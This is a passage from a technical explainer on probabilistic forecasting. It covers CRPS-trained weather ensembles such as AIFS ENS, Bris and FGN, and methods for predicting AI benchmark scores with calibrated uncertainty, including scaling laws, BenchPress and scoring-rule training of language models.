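Suppose the two members forecast 8°C and 14°C, and the outcome is 10°C. Their errors are 2°C and 4°C, which average 3°C. The formula pairs each member with itself as well as with the other, so the distances between members are 0, 6, 6 and 0°C, which also average 3°C. Subtracting half of that from the average error gives a CRPS of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5°C.

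The two zeros make the average distance too small, so the score rewards spread too little. If outcomes are normal and the central forecast is right, a model trained this way scores best with only 38% of the true spread. With four members, the best-scoring spread would be 63% of the true spread.

The fair CRPS removes the problem by leaving out the pairs of a member with itself. In the example, half the average distance becomes 3 and the score falls to zero, even though neither member was right. With two members, the fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, and otherwise equals the distance from the outcome to the nearer member. A model with an enormous spread would still score badly on average, because it draws the members at random and both would often land far from the outcome on the same side.

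But when every member except one matches the outcome exactly, the last member can take any value without affecting the fair CRPS. Lang and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely with the low-precision arithmetic that modellers use to save computing time. Their "almost fair" CRPS is therefore 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS.

| Members | Outcome | Ordinary CRPS | Fair CRPS | Almost fair CRPS |
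|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 10 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 8 and 14 | 17 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.075 |
| 10 and 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the almost fair score pushes the model slightly towards correcting the absurd 50°C, but it also slightly favours forecasts that are too narrow. Under the same assumptions as before, a model trained with two members would score best with about 95% of the true spread.

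### How noise becomes an ensemble

A network that always gives the same output for the same input can't produce different members. For each six-hour step, AIFS ENS therefore receives a fresh draw of random noise along with the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier. A small network converts the noise into numbers that rescale the main network's internal features. The model then uses its output as input for the next step, and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast.

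In training, both members start from the same past weather and use the same network weights, but receive different noise. They are scored against what the atmosphere did next with the almost fair CRPS, and training adjusts the weights to lower this score. The noise contains no information about the weather, but the model learns to use it to make the members differ more where the outcome is harder to predict.

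Most of the training used data for 1979 to 2017 from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Training began with single six-hour steps and ended with forecasts of up to three days, so that the model could learn how errors grow.

In daily use, 50 members also start from slightly different conditions, which ECMWF takes from its physics-based ensemble. The remaining member, called the control, starts from the best estimate of current conditions but still receives noise.

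Lang and colleagues found that individual members kept realistic detail for the whole forecast. In early versions, fine detail built up in fields that should be smooth, which is the opposite of blurring. The model predicts changes to the previous map, so when a weather system moves, the predicted change has to erase it from its old position, and small mistakes leave traces that accumulate. Lang and colleagues reduced the buildup by coarsening the previous map before adding the change.

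### Accuracy against the physics-based ensemble

At launch, ECMWF reported that AIFS ENS outperformed physics-based models on many measures, with gains of up to 20%. Lang and colleagues had compared 50-member ensembles from February to September 2024 and found improvements of 5% to 20% for most variables above the surface. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) extended the comparison to a full year and reported gains of up to 25%.

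The results were more mixed near the ground and very high up. When checked against weather stations, AIFS ENS was better than the physics-based ensemble for temperature throughout the 15 days, but for rain only in the first half. The physics-based ensemble was better for wind 10 metres above the ground. It was also better at around 16 km up, where AIFS ENS's training loss gave errors less weight.

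AIFS ENS also had mixed results in two events from April 2025. Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated it, AIFS ENS by more. Its coarser grid probably contributed, with points about 31 km apart compared with 9 km for the physics-based ensemble. During a heatwave in France two weeks later, AIFS ENS predicted higher and more accurate temperatures than the physics-based ensemble from about seven days ahead.

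These comparisons show that a model trained on the CRPS can compete with an excellent physics-based ensemble. They don't isolate the effect of the loss function, because the two systems differ in almost everything else. Isolating it would require comparing AIFS ENS with a model of the same design trained on squared error. ECMWF's guide for forecasters, *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, does say, without giving figures, that the ensemble identifies extremes better than AIFS Single.

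### Where the spread is too wide

In a calibrated ensemble, the standard deviation of the members (the spread) should on average match the root mean squared error of their mean. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports that the spread is too large for a range of variables, including temperature about 1.5 km up from day 2 to day 8.

The starting conditions are the likely cause. ECMWF makes them differ more from one another because its physics-based ensemble would otherwise be too narrow. AIFS ENS uses the same starting conditions but makes smaller errors, so it probably needs smaller differences. Lang and colleagues found better calibration in first tests with adjusted starting conditions.

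An ensemble with too much spread can change a decision. Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a true standard deviation of 2°C but the ensemble's is 2.5°C, and that damage begins 4°C above the central forecast. The true chance of damage is 2.3%, but the ensemble gives 5.5%. Someone with a cost-loss ratio of 5% would pay for protection that isn't worth the money.

Other faults concern the maps themselves:

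- Beyond about ten days, impossible pressures and temperatures can appear beneath high mountains such as the Andes, and they can make the spread there look enormous.
- Traces of rain, typically under 0.1 mm in six hours, appear in deserts. Over ten days they could add up to as much as 4 mm.
- Cloud maps look blocky because their detail is much coarser than that of other variables.
- Temperature forecasts sometimes become too cold after the first week, at high altitudes and around the Red Sea.

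### Training a regional model in three ways

The Norwegian Meteorological Institute has compared loss functions more directly, using its model Bris, which has grid points 2.5 km apart over the Nordic countries and 31 km apart elsewhere. Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025) examined three versions in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*. The first was trained on squared error and the second on the almost fair CRPS at each grid point. The third added a spectral term, which breaks each map into waves of different lengths and applies the same CRPS to the waves.

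They used all three to forecast rain showers on 8 June 2025, 18 hours ahead, and treated a forecast from the institute's physics-based regional system as the reference.

| Training loss | Rain map | Fine-scale detail in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Smooth; scattered showers look like widespread light rain | Too little |
| CRPS at each point | Local showers, but with a lot of small-scale noise | Too much |
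| CRPS at each point and on waves | Sharp showers with a little noise | Closest to the reference |

Changing from squared error to the CRPS therefore removed the blur but created another problem. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the version trained only on the point-by-point CRPS didn't go through the last stage of training, in which the model learns to forecast several steps ahead.

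Nordhagen and colleagues then tested the third version for a year at 254 Norwegian weather stations. Its fair CRPS was on average 13% lower than that of the 30-member physics-based ensemble for temperature and 10% lower for pressure, but less than 1% lower for wind and rain. Unlike AIFS ENS, it had too little spread. All its members started from the same conditions, which explains much of the shortfall, but the spread was too small even on the training data. During Storm Dave in April 2026, it placed the strong winds correctly but underestimated their peak.

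ECMWF has also moved away from scoring each point separately. According to ECMWF, version 2 of AIFS ENS replaces the almost fair CRPS with a "multi-scale loss" and no longer coarsens the previous map. Nordhagen and colleagues describe one such loss, which separates each map into large and small features and calculates a CRPS for each.

### Good forecasts for each town, wrong forecasts for the river

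The maps are noisy because the CRPS, averaged over places, scores the distribution for each place but not how the places vary together. Suppose two towns lie on the same river, and each has a 50% chance of 20 mm of rain. The river floods only if they receive 40 mm between them.

| Forecast | Chance of rain in each town | Chance that the river floods |
|---|---|---|
| Rain in both towns or neither | 50% | 50% |
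| Rain in each town independently | 50% | 25% |
| Rain in exactly one town | 50% | 0% |

All three forecasts have the same CRPS in each town, whatever happens. The river authority needs a joint forecast, which gives probabilities for combinations of outcomes, to know what to expect. A battery trader likewise needs a joint forecast of prices at different hours.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example of this. If a separate model forecast the weather at each location, each could have the best possible CRPS and the combined map would still be wrong.

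Their own model, Google's FGN, nevertheless produces good joint forecasts from training on the fair CRPS at each location. They attribute this to the way the model uses noise. In each step, all the differences between members come from a single list of 32 random numbers, although the output contains 87 million values. The same 32 numbers affect the whole globe, so the model can't vary each place independently, and learning how places vary together is probably the easiest way to forecast each one well.

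Bris, by contrast, receives four random numbers at each of 284,000 internal grid points. AIFS-CRPS also uses noise specific to each location. Alet and colleagues note that such noise adds fine-scale variation. This may help explain the noisy rain maps, although Bris also works at a much finer resolution.

Alet and colleagues tested the joint forecasts by calculating the CRPS for averages and maximums over areas from 120 km to 3,828 km across. FGN scored 8.7% better on averages and 7.5% better on maximums than GenCast, Google's previous leading model. FGN also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones about as accurately three days ahead as GenCast did two days ahead.

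FGN is larger than GenCast and combines four separately trained networks, which could account for part of the gain. But a smaller version with one network, trained only on single steps, still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

Some humidity maps show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the model's internal grid. Alet and colleagues suspect that the noise, with only 32 numbers, constrains the variation too tightly. One of the original networks produced unstable forecasts, so they retrained it from a different random start.

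### Diffusion models

GenCast is the main alternative to noise-driven models trained on the CRPS. It is a diffusion model, which starts with a map of random noise and repeatedly refines it into a forecast. It trains on whole maps, so it learns the joint distribution directly and does not need a limited amount of noise to keep the forecast consistent across locations.

The disadvantage is the computing needed for every forecast. GenCast runs its network 39 times for each 12-hour step, or 1,170 times for a 15-day forecast. FGN runs its network once for each six-hour step, or 60 times over the same 15 days. Each FGN forecast takes just under a minute on one Google AI chip, eight times faster than GenCast, even though its network is larger and it produces twice as many maps.

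Running the network only once per step also makes it practical to train over several steps in a row, as ECMWF and Google did. Lang and Magnusson say AIFS-CRPS was more accurate than diffusion models in tests. FGN's CRPS was better than GenCast's for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and forecast time, by 6.5% on average.

### Starting from a model trained on absolute error

A team with a point model doesn't have to begin again. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Bayesian Deep Learning and Ensemble Weather Forecasts*, first trained a version of the Pangu-Weather network on absolute error and then made it probabilistic. A revision in 2026, which calls the model Pangu-Bayes, has three stages:

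1. Train the network on absolute error for 60,000 steps.
2. Replace its fixed weights with normal distributions, and train for another 30,000 steps on absolute error plus a penalty for straying from the original weights.
3. Add a second network that makes small random changes to the starting conditions, and train both on the fair CRPS for 14,000 steps with eight members.

The CRPS stage takes only 13% of the steps, but each step requires more computing. The first stage accounts for about half of the six-hour forecasts that the main network makes in training, so a team that already had the point model could save roughly half of the computing. This estimate comes from the training schedule, and a model trained on the CRPS from the start might need fewer steps overall.

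The original 2025 version, which used hand-designed changes to the starting conditions and no CRPS training, shows why the last stage is useful. For surface temperature, its spread was 54% of the size that would match its errors after one day and 99% after ten. Simpler methods did worse. Adding the kind of noise used in earlier work to the point model's inputs made the spread much too narrow in one case and much too wide in another.

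The ensemble mean of this first version had a lower root mean squared error than the point model. This is partly expected, because the point model was trained to predict the median, while the mean minimizes expected squared error. On global scores, the revised model's ranking against GenCast and FGN depends on the variable and how far ahead it forecasts.

This method changes the original network, unlike the variance heads added to chemistry models. A team that needs to preserve its existing forecasts would have to keep a copy of the point model and run both.

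### The cost of fifty-one forecasts

The table compares the computing needed to train and run these models. The models use different chips, so the figures are only roughly comparable. TPUs are Google's AI chips.

| Model | Training loss | Training | One 15-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS, 31 km | Almost fair CRPS, two members | 128 GPUs for about 7 days | 4 minutes |
| AIFS-CRPS, 110 km | Almost fair CRPS, four members | 64 GPUs for about 4 days | 1 minute |
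| FGN, four networks | Fair CRPS, two members | 1,960 TPU-days | 1 minute |
| GenCast | Diffusion | 160 TPU-days | 8 minutes |
| Pangu-Bayes | Absolute error, then fair CRPS | 120 GPU-days | Half a minute |

GenCast needed far less training than FGN, so a diffusion model can be the cheaper choice for someone who runs few forecasts.

Training with two members roughly doubles the computation in each step, because the network has to run once per member. Nordhagen and colleagues needed 128 GPUs for two members and 256 for four. At that rate, a single-forecast model would need 64.

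Running one member takes almost the same compute as running a point model of the same size, so 51 members take about 51 times as much. At four minutes each, they take 3.4 hours on one GPU, or four minutes on 51 GPUs. This is still very little compared with what a physics-based model needs. ECMWF says AIFS ENS is over ten times faster than its physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Nordhagen and colleagues estimate that a three-day Bris member uses about 5 watt-hours, compared with 2,300 for its physics-based equivalent.

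Storage grows in the same proportion. AIFS-CRPS produces 87 maps of 542,080 points each at every step, so a 15-day forecast contains 2.8 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, one forecast takes up 5.7 gigabytes and 51 take up 289. Four runs a day would fill about 1.2 terabytes. Keeping only nine quantiles for each place would reduce this by more than 80%, but it would discard the joint forecast that the river authority needs.

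For rare events, even 51 members may be too few. If a damaging storm has a true chance of 2%, no member of a perfectly calibrated 51-member ensemble will show it 36% of the time. An estimated chance of 5% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is too large for a city whose cost-loss ratio is close to 5%. With 1,000 members, the standard error would fall to 0.7 points. Each run would then take 67 GPU-hours, at four minutes per member, and 5.7 terabytes of storage if ECMWF kept every map.

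AIFS ENS also adds maintenance work, because it still gets its starting conditions from the physics-based system. Version 1 performed worse when it started from the May 2026 upgrade of that system, so ECMWF had to replace version 1 on the same day as the upgrade.

Forecasters can't read 51 sets of maps, so they summarise them as probabilities, or as charts that show the range of members at one place. Someone who wants a single map can take the ensemble mean, which is blurred again, or one member, which looks realistic but typically has a larger error. ECMWF still runs AIFS Single, and combines its forecast with the 51 ensemble members to forecast tropical cyclones.

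## Predicting AI benchmark scores: average error and stated confidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that AI developers use to compare models, usually scored from 0 to 100. Companies now report more than 40 benchmark scores for some new models and run the same tests many more times during development. These evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*). Developers would therefore like to predict a model's score before paying to test it, or even to train it.

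A developer often mainly wants to know whether the score will pass a threshold. Suppose it must decide whether to run a $5,000 test, and overlooking a score above 80 would cost it $50,000. By the cost-loss rule, it should run the test if the chance of passing 80 exceeds 10%. Its forecasting method predicts 70 on each of two benchmarks and has an MAE of 6 points across both. The errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 points on one benchmark and 12 on the other.

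| Forecast of 70 | Standard deviation | Chance of passing 80 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady benchmark | 3 | 0.04% | Skip the test |
| Erratic benchmark | 12 | 20% | Run the test |
| Either one, using only the overall MAE | 7.5 | 9% | Skip the test |

A company that knew only the overall MAE would skip both tests, which is the wrong choice for the erratic benchmark.

### Predictions from a written description

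In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict benchmark scores using only a description of each benchmark. They collected 2,290 pairs of descriptions and scores from 1,519 papers. The descriptions included details such as the task, data source and scoring method, but left out the benchmark's name and any results. All the scores were for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

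| Predictor | MAE, 2023–2024 results | MAE, 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all the scores | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Scores of benchmarks with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, an open model | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |

GPT-5 did about equally well on the 2025 results, which appeared after its training data ended, so its accuracy probably did not come only from memorized scores. In a pilot study, seven doctoral students had a mean absolute error of 19.6 on 140 predictions, and GPT-5 did better on the same cases.

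Park and colleagues used MAE only to judge the predictions. They did not train GPT-5 on it, so its answers need not be medians.

An MAE of nearly 15 points is too large for most threshold decisions, but the predictions may still help a researcher choose which of several planned benchmarks to build. Park and colleagues tested this on pairs of results that differed only in which part of a benchmark was used. GPT-5 had an MAE only 4 to 5 points lower than Qwen3-32B's, but it correctly picked the harder part nearly 20 percentage points more often.

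About a third of the 100 largest errors occurred because the model predicted a score too close to what random guessing would give. Another third occurred because it underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several steps of reasoning.

### Why lower error at high confidence is not calibration

Park and colleagues also had the models state a confidence for each prediction. As they raised the minimum confidence for including a prediction, the MAE tended to fall, but fewer predictions remained.

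The same pattern appeared in a test on newly released papers, in which GPT-5 could search the web. Its MAE was 14.1 across all 79 results but 9.3 on the 23 predictions with more than 50% confidence, which implies an MAE of about 16 on the other 56.

This shows that GPT-5's confidence partly tracked which predictions were better but, as Park and colleagues note, not that it was calibrated. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to some predictions being within 5 points of the true score, and 50% to others. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second are that close, higher confidence goes with smaller errors, but in both groups the stated confidence is more than twice the actual rate.

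Stated confidence must also refer to a definite event to be calibrated. A user can't get the chance of a score above 80 from "70, with 60% confidence" without knowing which scores would count as correct.

A developer can interpret each confidence level by checking past errors at that level. If the errors in the test on new papers were normally distributed, a score above 80 would follow a forecast of 70 about 20% of the time when GPT-5 was confident and about 31% of the time otherwise. These estimates are rough because 23 cases are too few to show reliably how often large errors occur.

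### Filling in missing scores

A developer who has already run a few tests can make much better predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found only 23.3% of the possible scores and built a method called BenchPress to estimate the rest.

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)), known as its logit, and puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts

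overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂.

The offsets account for some models being stronger overall and some benchmarks being easier. The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model, and v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark. Together they allow the predictions to reflect that a model may do better on some kinds of test than its overall strength would suggest. BenchPress fits these four numbers by minimising squared error on the known scores plus a penalty for large values, then converts its predictions back to ordinary scores.

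The logit conversion also changes what the forecast means. Minimizing squared error on the logits gives a forecast of their mean. If the logits are distributed symmetrically, their mean is also their median, so converting it back gives the median score, which can differ from the mean score.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median absolute error of 4.6 points. When it predicted a model's other scores from its results on five well-chosen benchmarks, the median error was 3.93 points. The median error was 4.83 points for 27 newly released models, where BenchPress had five scores for each model and otherwise used only data from before its release.

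These figures are not comparable with GPT-5's MAE, because BenchPress uses the model's other scores and the median absolute error is not affected by the size of the largest misses. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the median because a few very large errors would otherwise dominate the result, but those errors matter to someone who needs to know whether a score might pass a threshold.

If BenchPress's errors were normally distributed, a median absolute error of 4.6 would mean that a model predicted to score 70 had a 7% chance of scoring above 80. If the errors followed the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, the chance would be 11%. A company with a 10% cutoff would make a different decision in each case.

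The error in points also depends on the score, so a single figure for all benchmarks hides this variation. If the logit is 0.5 too low, a forecast of 50 should have been 62, an error of 12 points, but a forecast of 95 should have been 97, an error of only 2.

BenchPress therefore also gives each prediction a 90% interval, calibrated by the conformal method described for molecules, and a probability that the prediction is reliable. Both depend on how many scores are available for the model and the benchmark, whether similar models exist, and how much several prediction methods disagree.

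Some of the error comes from the scores themselves. Repeating the same test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can change it by more than 5. Even a perfect forecast of a model's ability would miss some published scores by several points.

### Scaling laws that forecast a distribution

BenchPress cannot predict scores for a model that nobody has trained or tested. Developers can instead use a scaling law, a formula for how performance changes with model size and amount of training data. They fit it to existing models and extrapolate to a larger one.

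Earlier scaling laws for benchmark scores usually gave only point forecasts. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents one that forecasts a distribution, fitted to 285 models and 12 benchmarks. It assumes that each model has four underlying skills, which depend on its size, training data and model family, and which determine its expected score on each benchmark.

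The actual score then follows a beta distribution, which, unlike a normal distribution, cannot go below 0 or above 100%. If the expected score, as a fraction, is μ, the variance is

μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ),

where φ is a precision that the model learns for each benchmark. With an expected score of 70%, a precision of 100 gives a standard deviation of 4.6 points and a 1% chance of passing 80. A precision of 20 gives a standard deviation of 10 points and a 16% chance.

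Cai and colleagues estimated these quantities by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic score. To forecast a new model's score, they repeatedly drew plausible values for the formula's parameters and the family's skills, then drew a score from the resulting beta distribution. The middle 95% of the drawn scores formed the prediction interval.

Nearly all the intervals contained the actual score for models left out of the fit, such as Llama 3 70B, although the fit included smaller models from the same families. This is encouraging, but the test covered only about ten models, and a forecast that is too high for a model on one benchmark is probably too high on others.

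Most of the intervals were narrow, except those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. Scores on these two benchmarks do not rise steadily with model size. The width of the intervals came mainly from the spread of scores around their expected values, not from uncertainty about the formula's parameters, so fitting the same formula to more models would not narrow the intervals much.

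### Why refitting the curve understates the uncertainty

The bootstrap is a simpler way to get an interval. The developer refits the scaling law many times, each time on a random sample of past training runs, with repeats allowed. The spread of the resulting predictions serves as the interval.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) explains that this interval is too narrow because it accounts for uncertainty in the fitted curve but not for the scatter of new results around it. Suppose 100 measurements have a standard deviation of 10. Their average has a standard error of 1, so its 95% interval extends about 2 on either side, and only about 15% of new measurements would fall inside it. With 10,000 measurements, the interval would be a tenth as wide and would contain under 2% of new ones.

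The bootstrap also misses errors in the formula itself. If the true curve flattens out and the formula does not allow for this, every refit will be wrong in a similar way.

Bryant and Liu instead measure how well the formula has extrapolated in the past:

1. Sort the training runs by the quantity to be extrapolated, such as computing power.
2. Fit the formula to the lowest 40% and predict the rest.
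3. Record each error as the logarithm of the predicted value minus the logarithm of the actual one.
4. Move the cut up by 5 percentage points and repeat, until it passes 85%.
5. For a 90% interval, take the range that leaves out 5% of the errors at each end, and apply it to the new prediction.

Suppose this range runs from −0.02 to 0.06 because past predictions were more often too high than too low. A new prediction of 2.50 would then get an interval from 2.35 to 2.55, which extends further below the prediction than above it. This corrects for some of the formula's bias, which the bootstrap cannot do.

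The intervals were much wider for small models trained on simple children's stories than for the runs behind Chinchilla, a well-known scaling law. Bryant and Liu's formula was also less accurate for the story models. When they used it to predict the runs that used the most compute from those that used less, its typical error was about 20%, compared with under 1% for the Chinchilla runs.

The usual conformal guarantee does not strictly apply here, because a run larger than all previous ones is not exchangeable with them. Bryant and Liu also predict validation loss rather than benchmark scores. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts unseen data. A developer who wants a benchmark score would need a second formula to convert the loss, and the conversion adds error.

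### Asking a language model for a 90% interval

A developer could also ask a language model for an interval directly. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how reliable such intervals are on 1,000 numerical questions about news events, such as the size of a silver shortage. Eleven language models could search a fixed collection of news articles before giving a 90% interval for each answer.

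None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of these figures is 1 to 2 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the shortfall.

Suppose a model predicts a benchmark score of 70 with a 90% interval from 58 to 82. If its errors are normal and the interval is accurate, the chance of passing 80 is 9%. If such intervals contain only 75% of outcomes, the chance is 17%. In that case, the company with the 10% cutoff would wrongly skip its test if it trusted the stated 90%.

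The models did give wider intervals on questions where their estimates were less accurate. As with GPT-5's confidence in its benchmark predictions, the relative uncertainty was informative even though the stated probabilities were unreliable. Most models had over 80% coverage for answers between 1 and 10, but under 65% for answers above 100,000. Benchmark scores are not that large, so the average shortfall in coverage may not apply to them.

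When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.4 for an interval without specifying 90%, its coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%.

Coverage alone would reward a model for giving absurdly wide intervals, so they also used the interval score. For a 90% interval, this is

width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside.

The interval score for a 90% interval equals 20 times the sum of the pinball losses at the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles, and lower scores are better. If the outcome is 80, an interval from 62 to 78 scores 16 for its width plus 20 × 2 for missing by 2, or 56 in total, while one from 55 to 85 scores 30. Qin and Andriushchenko took logarithms first, so that questions with large answers would not dominate the average. On this measure GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5.4, despite slightly lower coverage. Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, so the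 latest models may do better than those tested.

### Training one language model on five scoring rules

A developer can train a language model on a proper scoring rule instead of correcting its stated uncertainty afterwards. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) does this for yes-or-no questions about news events. A company that only wants to know whether a benchmark score will pass 80 could also ask a yes-or-no question.

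Five versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B were trained on 7,076 questions, each version with a different proper scoring rule. The model gave eight answers to each question. Training made the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely.

The rules included the logarithmic score and the Brier score, which is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results on 965 new questions. Lower is better in every column. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

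| Training rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 |

The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. But the difference in Brier score between these two is tiny, and when Turtel and colleagues trained each of them three times, the logarithmic version had the slightly better average, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Its calibration error was still lower, at 0.043 against 0.066.

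All five rules are proper, so with unlimited data and training, a flexible enough model should learn the same forecasts from each. But Turtel and colleagues trained for only 200 steps, so the results depended on which mistakes each rule corrected most strongly.

Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 2% in one answer and 10% in another, and the event happens. The logarithmic scores of the two answers differ by 1.61. If the answers had been 50% and 58%, the scores would have differed by 0.15. Under the Brier score, the differences are 0.15 for the first pair and 0.07 for the second. The logarithmic score therefore puts far more emphasis than the Brier score on correcting probabilities that are much too low. The Gaussian log-likelihood similarly changed which errors had the most influence on the sine-wave network's training.

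The two beta rules let the developer choose which cost-loss ratios to emphasize. One can think of each rule as averaging the losses of many decision-makers who follow the cost-loss rule with different ratios. The Brier score weights all ratios equally, while Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to ratios around 12.5% and Beta(8,8) to ratios around 50%.

Training on the score that matters to the user did not reliably give the best result on that score. The version trained on Beta(2,8), which might seem the natural choice for the company with a 10% cutoff, did slightly worse on that rule than the versions trained on the logarithmic and Brier scores. The version trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst result of the five on its own rule.

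These comparisons are limited because each result comes from a single training run, apart from the repeated runs for the logarithmic and Brier scores. Turtel and colleagues also used the same training settings for every rule, although some rules might have worked better with different settings.

For a developer with limited training time, choosing between the logarithmic and Brier scores mattered much less than training on one of them. Training on either lowered the Brier score by about 0.021, roughly 40 times the difference between them in the main comparison. The logarithmic score is the better starting point if calibration matters most. A developer who wants to use another rule should train with it several times and compare the results on held-out questions, weighing errors by their consequences for the actual decision.
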